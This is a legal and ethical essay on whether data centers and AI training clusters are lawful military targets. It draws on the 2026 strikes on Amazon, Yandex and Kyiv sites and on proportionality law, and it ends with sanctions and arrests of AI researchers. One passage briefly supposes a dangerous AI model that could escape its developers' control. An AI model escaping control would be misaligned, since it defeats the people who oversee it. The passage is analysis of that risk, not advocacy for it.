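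Iran gave more than one reason for the attacks. State television said the Guards wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt reply that an attacker must identify that role before attacking. The Intercept reported that Iran wanted to highlight the role. That would be no better as a justification, because publicity is not a military advantage. The Guards said they attacked in Bahrain because Amazon hosted American military work there, which would be a relevant reason if true. Amazon declined to comment.

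The American military uses Amazon's cloud. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and it hosts Palantir's Maven targeting system. But the Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. An Air Force contractor told reporters that sensitive government work stays in American facilities, though some "contractor and non-operational data" might have been at the damaged sites. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any military was using the damaged sites. If one was, they think it was more likely to be running AI than storing files, because distance slows a system's response.

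The RUSI researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. They suggest it wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt or learn about military systems, and make ordinary people feel the war. Of these aims, only disrupting military systems could give it a military advantage, and the researchers doubt that Iran was very confident it could do so.

Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful unless a military was using the sites or was almost certain to do so, but they say the public facts are not enough for a final judgment. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. The Iranian agency Mehr News argues in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* that Iran was justified in hitting data centers that supported American operations, though it accepts that a data center's military importance does not by itself make it a lawful target. Iran's defense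 needs evidence that it had before the attack. If its commanders were guessing, they broke the rule on doubt, even if someone later finds an American military server there.

Iran damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, but satellite images later supported the claim, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). Iran described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, but retaliation does not make a building a military objective. Schmitt adds that a state may not respond to an American violation by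 attacking a third country, which would apply to Bahrain.

The United States and Israel have attacked data centers too, bombing at least two in Tehran in March. One was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards were using the building for military work, the case for attacking it could be stronger than Iran's case against Amazon.

### Contracts and trained models

Armies now buy much of their computing from companies that also serve the public. Buzatu describes how the main AI developers came to allow more military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta gave defense agencies access to its Llama models later that year, and Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons in February 2025. Israel reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and used the same cloud to run an OpenAI model, until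 Microsoft cut off the military unit involved. An army can therefore depend on a company's data center in a country that is not at war.

Klonowska and Schmitt say that a supply contract between a company and an army does not make the company's data centers military objectives. The particular building must serve the army, or the attacker must have firm grounds to expect that it will. They also exclude a data center that helped train a military model before the army deployed it, if the center has no current or planned military role.

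The Intercept raised that problem about Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana, where 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. American forces reportedly used Claude against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said the site's status depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. An enemy might lawfully attack it if it is still training the model for military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects, but past training would not be enough.

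Kalpouzos is more willing than Klonowska and Schmitt to infer military use from a contract. He regards any center that supports the Pentagon's shared cloud contract as a lawful target. That is easy to accept for the sites in Iowa and Virginia that Microsoft reserves for the Defense Department, but less clear for a center whose only military customer keeps personnel records there. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of records on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which would contribute nothing to military action.

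The rule on past training may protect developers less than it seems to, because they keep training new versions of their models. If an army regularly adopts the latest one, an attacker could argue that the cluster is always training the army's next model. The attacker would still need evidence that the army planned to use that version, and would have to show what he gained by delaying it, since copies of the current model would keep running elsewhere.

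### How certain future military use must be

A government planning a preventive strike can seldom point to a data center's current military use, because the model it fears does not exist yet. Its legal case then rests on the data center's purpose, meaning its intended future use.

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, interpret purpose broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a data center can be a military objective before any army uses it. A contract for military use of its equipment may be enough to show what the enemy intends. They also consider what the machines can do, so servers with "specific capabilities to serve a military interest" could qualify, as could computers powerful enough to run battlefield simulations. They apply similar reasoning to 3D printers, which can switch from making phone cases to making drone parts by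 loading a different file.

Almost any large cluster of AI chips can do military work with different software, so a test based on capability alone would cover nearly all of them. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such objects are targets, and they require a definite military advantage as well. But they leave it unclear when capability is enough.

Schmitt wants evidence about the enemy's plans. In his guide to infrastructure, the evidence must be reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. He rules out worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use". His article with Klonowska sets a higher standard, near certainty. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, specifies no probability. Its test is what a reasonable attacker would conclude from the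 information available.

Lawyers can apply the reasonable-attacker test flexibly. Biggerstaff cites a US Navy handbook in which the runways of a civilian airport may become military objectives after bombs have wrecked the runways at air bases, even if the air force has not moved in yet, because it has few other places to go. The same could happen to data centers. Destroying an army's own servers makes it more likely that the army will turn to commercial ones, so an attacker can gradually turn civilian data centers into lawful targets.

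In 2000 Ethiopian aircraft bombed a new power station at Hirgigo in Eritrea that was not yet supplying the country. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission decided in 2005 that the unfinished station was already a military objective, partly because it would supply an area with a major port and naval base. The Commission added that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this reasoning drops the requirement that the advantage be military. The point about the naval base is easier to defend, because the base would be a military user of the electricity.

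Ukraine has since attacked a data center at the same stage. In October 2026, according to Mint's *Decoded*, it struck three data centers belonging to the technology company Yandex and then one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. An unfinished data center isn't yet in use, so Ukraine would have to show that Russian forces were going to use it. When Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers in September, it claimed that they were already processing military intelligence. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions that these attacks raise.

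Before a preventive strike on an AI project, the two states are at peace, so it is hard to say what military action the data center would contribute to. The attacker has to argue that the model being trained there would help the enemy in the war that the strike would start. If training has eight months left and the war lasts 12 days, as the war between Israel and Iran did in June 2025, the model will not be finished before the fighting ends.

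### Industry that pays for a war

The United States reads the definition more broadly than most countries do. Its manual includes objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", which can cover an industry whose earnings pay for the war (oil exports are the usual example).

Biggerstaff defends this view. If an attacker can trace the money from a particular oil port to military operations, he sees no reason to ignore the link just because the oil was sold first. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that the oil industry provides about 90 percent of Russia's defense budget. Biggerstaff argues that such heavy dependence makes it more likely that some ports have a provable link to the fighting. He does not claim that every source of revenue is a target. A former Pentagon general counsel has acknowledged that each extra step in the chain generally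 makes the military advantage less definite.

Most states and commentators reject the American view. Nearly all productive work helps a country at war pay its bills, so a rule that allows attacks on oil terminals could soon allow attacks on car factories and banks. Schmitt adds that the loss of revenue may never affect the army, because any effect depends on markets, budgets and purchasing decisions, and the war could end before it is felt.

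Even the American view would rarely justify attacking an AI company for its earnings. The attacker would have to trace money from one data center to military operations, which is very hard in a large economy with many sources of tax. That could change if a government came to rely on AI revenue as Russia relies on oil. The United States would have the most to lose, since it has 45 percent of the world's 12,000 or more data centers by Moffet and Travers's figures.

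### Four data centers in a war

Suppose two states are at war, and one is considering attacks on four of the other's data centers.

At a *single-tenant training cluster*, one company trains a general model and has no military customers. No army uses the site, so only purpose could make it a military objective. Schmitt's view of the Wildberries warehouses was that ordinary electronic parts stay civilian until the army buys them or someone commits them to military production, even if they would fit a drone. By the same reasoning, the cluster is a civilian object, even though the attacker may feel sure that the enemy's army will want the model when it is ready. Alcala and Nasu might give more weight to the cluster's computing power, but they would still require a definite military advantage.

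After the company signs a *defense contract*, the data center's status depends on what the company has agreed to do and where. If officers will use the finished model through a cloud service in another city, the army is using that site, and the training cluster may be no more military than before. If the company will use the cluster to train a model that finds targets in drone footage, the cluster resembles a weapons factory. The attacker may not have to wait for the work to begin, because a contract that names the building and a starting date would probably satisfy Schmitt as well as Alcala and Nasu.

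A single rack of servers running an army's targeting system can make a shared cloud site a military objective. The prevailing view is that the whole building then becomes the target, even if civilian customers rent every other rack. Schmitt prefers a minority view, in which the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone. Moffet and Travers think a strike might be indiscriminate even with proof of military use, because a bomb cannot hit only the army's servers. In any case, a second building on the same campus remains civilian unless it has a military use or purpose of its own.

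A *state laboratory* is not a military objective just because a government owns it. Alcala and Nasu give El Capitan as an example of military computing. It is one of the world's fastest supercomputers and runs simulations for the American nuclear weapons program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A government laboratory that forecasts hurricanes on similar machines is civilian. A laboratory secretly building a superintelligence to disarm the enemy has a military purpose, and the dispute would be about whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

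Whether a data center qualifies as a military objective might depend on whether other laboratories could finish its work. Alcala and Nasu say that even a very valuable computer may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several data centers with copies of the same military data still offers a definite advantage, though a small one. Their view makes it easier to classify a data center as a military objective, but it leaves the attacker with less military gain to weigh against any civilian deaths.

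### Danger is not a contribution to military action

The risk that a project will lose control of its system does not make its researchers lawful targets or their cluster a military objective. That risk may be a strong reason to want the cluster gone, but it does not help an enemy fight, so it does not meet the first condition in Article 52(2).

A fertilizer plant on a river between two warring countries could pose the same problem. Engineers in the downstream country expect its rusting tanks to burst within a month and poison a city. But the plant does nothing for the upstream army, so bombing it would be an attack on a civilian object. That would be true even if the poison would also kill the downstream country's soldiers. Protecting one's own troops can be a military advantage, but an attacker has to meet both conditions.

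Britain once bombed a civilian ship in peacetime because it was dangerous. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. But the crew had left, and the owners had already lost the ship. A foreign government that bombed a working data center could expect a very different response, and under the prevailing view the bombing would start an armed conflict, to which Article 52(2) would apply.

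A government may fear both an accident and a military defeat, since a model capable enough to escape might also be capable enough to win a war. Its lawyers could cite the military threat to justify an attack, if they had evidence of it, but the risk of escape would not strengthen their case. They would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the military threat. Oddly, the law may also protect a reckless company that refuses all military work but not a careful one that trains a targeting model.

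Additional Protocol I gives some dangerous objects extra protection. Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release the water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. The protection ends only in narrow circumstances, such as when a nuclear power station's electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. States outside the Protocol have a weaker duty under customary law to take "particular care". Article 56 does not cover data centers or, as Schmitt notes, uranium enrichment plants and nuclear research facilities.

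An advocate of strikes on AI projects could fairly reply that Article 56 is about disasters that an attack would cause, such as the flood from a bombed dam. The strikes he supports are meant to prevent a disaster, and bombing a training cluster would normally stop the training. Article 56 therefore does not settle whether a state should be allowed to destroy a dangerous AI system, but neither it nor Article 52(2) gives a state permission to do so.

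Article 56 could still restrict an attack on AI infrastructure, because it also protects military objectives near a dam or nuclear power station if hitting them might release the water or radiation. Amazon owns a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. China and Russia have joined the Protocol, so neither could normally strike that campus lawfully if the attack endangered the reactors, even if the American military was using the servers.

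## Harm to the civilians who share a data center

Even when a shared data center is a military objective, the attacker must judge whether a strike would be proportionate before launching it. Lawyers agree that he must count the civilians he expects to kill, but disagree about whether he must also count the civilian customers' servers and files.

### Two ways to count the civilian part

If an attacker cannot strike the military part of a building separately, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security that the attacker then need not count damage to the building's civilian parts when weighing civilian harm. If an enemy commander works from one flat in an apartment block, the attacker can ignore damage to the other flats but must count harm to the people in them. In a data center, the attacker could ignore the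 loss of every civilian server in the building, but would still have to count harm to technicians inside and damage to nearby houses.

The Red Cross holds that an attacker must still count damage to any servers he can identify as purely civilian when he weighs the civilian harm of an attack. He must also look for a feasible way to spare them, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army.

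The American view is easier to apply, because a commander can see a building from the air but not which racks belong to a bank. It also gives an army less reason to hide among civilian customers. But it makes protection depend on which building the servers are in. If the bank's servers stood in a shed next door, the attacker would have to count damage to them under both views, although their owner and use would be the same. A shopkeeper who rents space in a data center also has no say over who rents the next rack. The Red Cross view fits the purpose of the rule better, and it only requires the attacker to count what he can reasonably identify.

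Oona Hathaway, Azmat Khan and Mara Revkin argue in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025) that attacks on objects shared by armies and civilians have become more common, and that the law leaves civilians too exposed to them. They draw partly on the American-led air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Like the Red Cross, whose position is close to theirs, they want attackers to give real weight to what civilians lose when a shared object is destroyed. Some of the increase may reflect more fighting in cities, where armies and civilians share roads, power and telephone networks. That would not weaken their proposal, since armies now share computing with civilians too.

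### One site under both views

A hypothetical data center has 1,000 racks of servers. An army uses 300 of them to coordinate its drones, and the other 700 serve a bank, a hospital group and several thousand small businesses. All the racks share one hall, so a missile cannot hit only the army's machines. The attacker expects a strike to kill four night staff, wreck a repair shop next door, and cause one patient's death because the hospitals will lose access to their records.

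| Expected effect | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Four night staff die | Counts | Counts |
| Repair shop next door is wrecked | Counts | Counts |
| One patient dies after hospitals lose their records | Counts | Counts |
| 700 civilian racks are destroyed | Does not count | Counts |
| Customers lose their only copies of files | Does not count by itself | Disputed |
| Shoppers cannot pay by card for an afternoon | Does not count | Does not count |

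Under either view, the case depends on the civilian harm and the military gain, and the 30/70 split of floor space measures neither. If only these 300 racks can coordinate the drones, and the army would need three weeks to replace them during an offensive, the military gain might justify five deaths and the loss of the civilian racks. If the army keeps working copies at two other sites, the strike might interrupt coordination for only an hour, and five deaths would probably be excessive under either view.

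The two views lead to different conclusions when few people are in danger. Suppose the site runs unattended at night, the hospitals have a backup and nobody lives or works nearby. On the American view, there is almost no harm to weigh against the gain from even an hour's interruption, so the attacker may go ahead. On the Red Cross view, he must also justify destroying 700 civilian racks for that hour, and he should probably call off the strike. The case is plausible because large data centers need few staff at night.

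The Red Cross and American positions could converge again if the army's racks stood in a separate hall that an attacker could hit alone. The Red Cross would then require the attacker to hit only that hall. The American argument for ignoring the civilian racks would also be weaker, because it applies most clearly to buildings where an attacker cannot hit one part without the rest.

### Deaths, lost services and inconvenience

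The harm an attacker must weigh can be indirect. If a strike on a data center disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result, the attacker must count her death just as he would count the death of someone inside the data center, provided that he could have foreseen it.

Inconvenience to civilians does not count as harm in the legal assessment. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts after the Iranian strikes. Losing access would matter legally only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled how to treat losses that fall between inconvenience and physical harm. For example, a month-long payment outage can ruin a business without injuring anyone or damaging the business's property.

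Harm to civilians is also hard to foresee, because cloud companies keep quiet about what each site hosts. An attacker might say that he expected no deaths because he knew of no hospital among the customers. That excuse gets weaker with every strike, since anyone who attacks a large public cloud can now read about which services failed in earlier attacks. He can foresee deaths without knowing which patients will die, just as a pilot can when he bombs a bridge at rush hour.

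The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that after Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in September 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the centers carried rapid alerts about incoming missiles and drones. If a strike delays those alerts, people may die in a later raid because they did not reach a shelter. An army that launches both the strike and the raid could foresee these deaths.

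### Whether data is an object

Attackers must count damage to civilian objects, so the protection of digital medical records and land registries depends heavily on whether data counts as an object. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I describes an object as something visible and tangible. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations concluded that data does not qualify. On their reading, an army that deletes a land registry without harming any machine has not damaged an object, though any injuries that followed would count. Israel has taken the same position.

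The main argument for treating data as a civilian object is based on the law's purpose. An army that burns a paper land registry destroys a civilian object, and it would be strange if families lost that protection because their land records were digital. The Red Cross has made this argument about essential civilian data. In 2015, the law professor Kubo Mačák added an argument from the text. The French version of the Protocol, which has equal authority, uses the word *biens*, meaning goods or property, which can include intangible things. France and Norway have said that the rules on targeting protect civilian data, at least in some forms.

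Schmitt has replied that this would forbid too much. Armies have long interfered with enemy broadcasts and propaganda without anyone calling it an attack on civilian property, and deleting a post from a civilian website seems no worse. Some of the Tallinn experts favored protecting only data essential to civilian life, such as social security or tax records. That answers Schmitt's objection fairly well, although states would have to agree on what is essential. The case for protecting hospitals' data is stronger, because many lawyers think the separate duty to respect medical services covers the records needed to treat patients.

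A missile destroys the servers as well as the data, and everyone accepts that a server is an object. The Red Cross counts the loss of the servers whether or not data is also an object, so its question is how much weight that loss carries. If data is not an object, losing a drive that holds a clinic's only patient records counts no more than losing a blank one, but if data is an object, the records may count for far more than the drive. An attacker may reasonably expect some customers, but not all, to have backups elsewhere.

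### What the Amazon strikes did to customers

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 cut off banking and food-delivery apps in the United Arab Emirates within hours. The explosions damaged Amazon's facilities, and Amazon said that the strikes also disrupted the power supply and that putting out the fires caused water damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

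Amazon groups nearby data centers into availability zones, so that customers who keep copies in two zones should be safe if one fails. This was not enough in Bahrain, where one zone was damaged in March and trouble in a second took the whole region offline in April. Most customers had by then moved to other regions, as Amazon had urged after the first zone was damaged. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, in the Times of Israel, reports Amazon's admission that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

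In mid-September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* noted that it gave no date for finishing. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had restored their services elsewhere, but Amazon did not say how much data the others had lost.

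### Kyiv and Yandex

Russia had damaged Ukrainian data centers before, but in September 2026 it began hitting them systematically. A drone attack on 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The next day an attack destroyed the data center that housed equipment for the hosting company MiroHost. MiroHost's founder said that 90 to 95 percent of its customers used servers abroad and noticed nothing. Two television channels, one of them a military outlet, suspended their broadcasts on 26 September, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

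The weapons also killed and wounded people directly. A drone attack on central Kyiv on 25 September killed four people and hit the offices of Datagroup, a large telecom company, according to 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026), a Hungarian report based on *The Guardian*. Two days later, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that attacks on another data center had wounded two children and an adult, according to Infostart's *Az oroszok megpróbálják ledarálni az ukránok adatközpontjait, ezzel elvágva a kommunikációt* (2026).

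In October, ballistic missiles destroyed Datagroup's data center in Kyiv. No staff were hurt, and the company kept running from backup sites, according to Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026). The next day, an attack damaged GigaCenter, another Kyiv data center, whose customers include banks and government agencies (Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026)).

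Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from a Russian state agency, counted five targets in October from the Defense Ministry's announcements. The ministry's count is probably too low, because Mediasat names four data centers in Kyiv that Russian attacks damaged or shut down that month, and only Datagroup appears on both lists. The ministry has since claimed more strikes. Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper, reported one on the server rooms of MKM Telecom. TASS's *Russian strikes hit Ukrainian data center, logistics hubs, locomotive*, published on 2 December, reported the latest, on a data center in Dnipro.

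Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. On 8 October its drones set fire to the company's data center in Sasovo, which houses tens of thousands of servers. The websites of Russian Railways and several other companies had problems, a state bus company near Moscow stopped selling tickets online, and one monitoring service received 58,268 complaints in a day, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. A day later, Ukraine struck a second Yandex site, in Kaluga. Russian media reported no injuries among employees at either site (UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*).

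A third strike, in Vladimir, halted a data center built for up to 2,880 racks and disrupted more than 80 Yandex services. It also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city, including to people who had never used Yandex. Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* cites the regional governor, who said that by Sunday morning crews had restored heating, water and about 80 percent of the electricity. Under both legal views, an attacker has to count the damage to a civilian substation outside the target.

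The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that, at first, nobody outside Ukraine's forces could tell whether Ukraine had aimed at the plant or the data center. Zelensky then described the strike as a response to Russian attacks on similar Ukrainian sites, which suggests that the data center was the target. If Ukraine had aimed at the plant, even the American view would have counted the damage to Yandex customers' servers in full, as harm to civilian property next to a target.

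On 10 November Yandex said that it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and could not restore the other 2.84 percent. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Only customers who had no backups on the platform lost data. Experts told Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. By 2 December Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files in Yandex Disk, its storage service, according to the newspaper Vedomosti.

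Yandex's AI hardware apparently fared better than its customers' data. The company said that all three of its supercomputers had escaped damage and that it had moved them to new sites, Inc. Russia reported. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* had said the machines were unlikely to survive, given the size of the fire. Yandex has a reason to reassure investors, and nobody independent seems to have inspected the machines. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military technology, still expects the strikes to set Russian AI back significantly (Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*). But if Yandex's account is true, a government that bombed those sites to stop AI training would have destroyed the public's files and left the supercomputers intact.

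### A fire without a war

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at the South Korean government's main data center in Daejeon knocked out 709 government systems, including postal banking and the website where people request official documents. Bereaved families could no longer book cremations online and had to contact crematoriums themselves. Full recovery took about three months, even though South Korea was at peace and nobody was trying to attack the building.

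The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files, which were stored on a drive with no outside backup. That is less than a hundredth of Meduza's estimate for Yandex, but terabytes are a poor measure of harm, because losing a few gigabytes of unique case files can matter more than losing a much larger amount of copied video.

In Daejeon, Moscow and the Gulf, the best-documented harm to people outside the building was lost service and lost data. Reports of the 2026 strikes attribute deaths to the weapons and none to the outages, but deaths from outages would be hard to detect because a patient's death after a delayed scan looks much like any other patient's death. An attacker who counts only proven deaths and physical damage can therefore leave out most of the known harm these strikes did to the public.

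### The raid on Vemork and the ferry Hydro

The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues for a stricter moral standard. A soldier must avoid aiming at civilians, try to reduce the harm he foresees, and accept some risk to himself in doing so.

One of Walzer's examples is the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British and Norwegian planners chose a ground attack because bombing was more likely to hurt people who lived nearby. The first attempt, in November 1942, failed when both gliders and one of the aircraft towing them crashed. The crashes killed seven airmen and 11 of the 34 men in the gliders, and the Germans killed the other 23. In February 1943 a small party of Norwegian commandos got into the plant at night, blew up the heavy-water cells and escaped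 without a death on either side.

The Germans repaired the plant and strengthened its guard. In November 1943 American bombers attacked it and killed 22 Norwegian civilians, by Walzer's figure. He thinks the bombing was justified by then because another raid had become so dangerous. But he would not have accepted it in 1942, when risking soldiers still offered a reasonable chance of sparing the civilians. The bombs mostly missed the heavy water, though the attack helped persuade the Germans to move the remaining stock to Germany.

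To get there, the barrels had to cross Lake Tinn on the *Hydro*, a railway ferry that also carried ordinary passengers. Norwegian saboteurs hid explosives on board, and the ferry sank on Sunday, 20 February 1944. Eighteen people died (14 Norwegians and four German soldiers), and 29 survived. The saboteurs had preferred a Sunday because fewer people would be traveling, but they could not warn the passengers without alerting the Germans. They timed the explosion for deep water, where nobody could salvage the barrels.

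The *Hydro* was a shared object, like the hypothetical data center. Its military cargo made it a target, and the attackers could not sink the cargo without endangering the passengers. The deaths of the 14 Norwegians count in full under either legal view, and only the loss of the ferry itself is in dispute. Whether the deaths were proportionate depends on what the saboteurs and their superiors in London reasonably believed about a German atomic bomb. Historians now think that Germany was far from building one.

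An army that attacks a data center with drones risks none of its own people, so to meet Walzer's demand it has to accept other disadvantages. It could use smaller warheads, though it might then have to strike again. It could also wait for a night when fewer staff are on duty, or give up some surprise by warning the operator. A warning would give technicians time to leave and hospitals time to copy their records, but the defending army could copy its own files in the same hours. A warning therefore works best when the attacker wants to destroy scarce chips, which nobody can remove from the building at short notice. If the target is stored military data, a warning may defeat the purpose of the strike.

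### What the defender owes its own civilians

Additional Protocol I also requires the government whose army uses the data center to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and protect its civilians from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Even if the government fails to do this, the attacker still has to count the harm to those civilians.

Klonowska and Schmitt describe several ways to apply this duty to computing. An army can stay out of commercial data centers. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents and plans in a military data center, so North Korean attacks on it did not affect civilian services. An army can also put its machines in separate buildings, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the US Defense Department. If it has to share a data center, it can avoid sites that hold health or banking data.

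Separating military from civilian computing costs money and sometimes reduces capability. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that it could not obtain from state-owned centers. A poor country under attack may have even less choice. But separation can be feasible even when it is inconvenient, and a government that could afford a separate building for its targeting system has a weak excuse for renting server racks next to a hospital's.

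Since the strikes began, governments have talked more about fortifying data centers than about separating military servers from civilian ones. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground, and the Emirates are considering underground and blast-resistant sites. The governor of Kemerovo, in Siberia, wants to put Russian data centers in disused open-pit mines. Bunkers protect civilian servers against drones, but a hospital's servers are still inside a military target if they share a bunker with the army's.

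Dispersing data centers helps more with outages. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in or around Moscow. Ukraine's networks are less centralized, and Bendett thinks Russia would have to hit a hundred sites continuously to take the country offline.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build large AI data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. This is practical for training clusters, which do not need to be near their users. It is harder for the cloud services that run payments and hospital software, because distance slows them down. Remote siting would also fail to protect the public if the same machines both trained AI and ran those services. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data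 Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that two of the Yandex sites combined everyday cloud services with AI.

### Whether separation invites attack

A government would find it easier to consider attacking a desert cluster with 30 staff than a data center in a city, because its lawyers would have less civilian harm to weigh and it would have fewer deaths to explain. Critics raised a similar worry in 1962, when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that a nuclear war should be fought against military forces and not cities. They feared that a war that seemed survivable would also seem more acceptable to start.

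An enemy might hesitate to strike an AI cluster if doing so would cut off a million people's bank accounts. But leaving clusters among civilian users for that reason would use the bank's customers as a shield, and the law forbids armies to use civilians to protect military objectives. It also might not work, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all struck data centers full of civilian customers. A Russian military blogger quoted in the Kyiv Independent says that attacks on data centers had been an informal red line until Russia crossed it. If he is right, fear of retaliation held each side back, and that fear does not depend on civilians sharing a building with an army.

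Separating military from civilian computing also reduces the number of lawful targets. If the army moves out of a commercial cloud, an attacker can no longer cite one army rack as legal justification for bombing the whole building. Moving a company's training cluster to a desert means that fewer people would die if someone attacked it, but it does not make the cluster a military objective.

Putting a data center in a remote place could still lead to more deaths if it made attacks much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike on a city site would kill 50 civilians and has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, or one expected death a year. If a strike on a remote site would kill three, the remote site would be as deadly only if the yearly chance of a strike rose to about 33 percent. But this counts only deaths at the site. If a strike might start a war that kills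 100,000 people, even a small increase in the chance of a strike would outweigh the lives saved by moving the building.

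## Coercion short of killing and bombing

A government that rules out killing researchers and bombing data centers can still make frontier AI harder to build. It can withhold chips, freeze bank accounts, arrest or blackmail people, or interfere with their computers. Noncombatant immunity forbids few of these measures, because it protects civilians from attack, and Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence. A tariff that puts thousands of foreign factory workers out of a job is not an attack under this definition, even though it harms them.

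Civilians also have rights to liberty, property, work and privacy, but these are weaker than the right not to be killed, and governments often limit them for people who have done nothing wrong. In an epidemic, a health officer may confine a healthy traveler for two weeks because she might be infected, but he may not shoot her to stop the disease from spreading. The government may owe her compensation for the lost time, which she could not receive if she were dead. Likewise, some kinds of pressure on an AI researcher could be legitimate even though she remains fully immune from attack.

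### From chip controls to power cuts

*Chip export controls* are the mildest measure, because they restrict what people can buy without taking what they already own. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times since. The controls target a whole country's AI projects, so they also affect a hospital that wants chips to read scans, and a company cannot escape them by giving up frontier research. This breadth would be a serious objection to a harsher measure, but it matters less here because most buyers can manage with slower chips or rent computing abroad.

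*Sanctions* can target a single firm. In January 2025 the United States put the Chinese AI company Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling it American technology without a license. Zhipu kept releasing models. Harsher sanctions would freeze a company's money, which might leave its cleaners without wages and its customers without a service they had paid for. The company can escape the sanctions by abandoning the work, if the government has said what it wants and keeps its promise to lift them.

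*Sanctions on named researchers* freeze their assets and stop them from traveling. These sanctions can be more precise than sanctions on a firm, but they amount to a public accusation, often based on secret evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. A freeze also hurts family members who depend on the money, although the UN's rules for Iran exempted money for food, rent and medicine.

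A researcher should be able to end the sanctions by resigning, but governments are slow to update their lists. When the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Iran, *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025), came back into force in September 2025, it still included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had died nearly five years earlier.

A foreign government can usually *arrest* a researcher only if she travels, and it needs a criminal charge, which is hard to find when training a large model is legal. If she is charged for something she has already done, giving up the work does not free her. Her own government may also retaliate against people who had nothing to do with the case. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians,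 and it held them for more than 1,000 days, until Meng went home.

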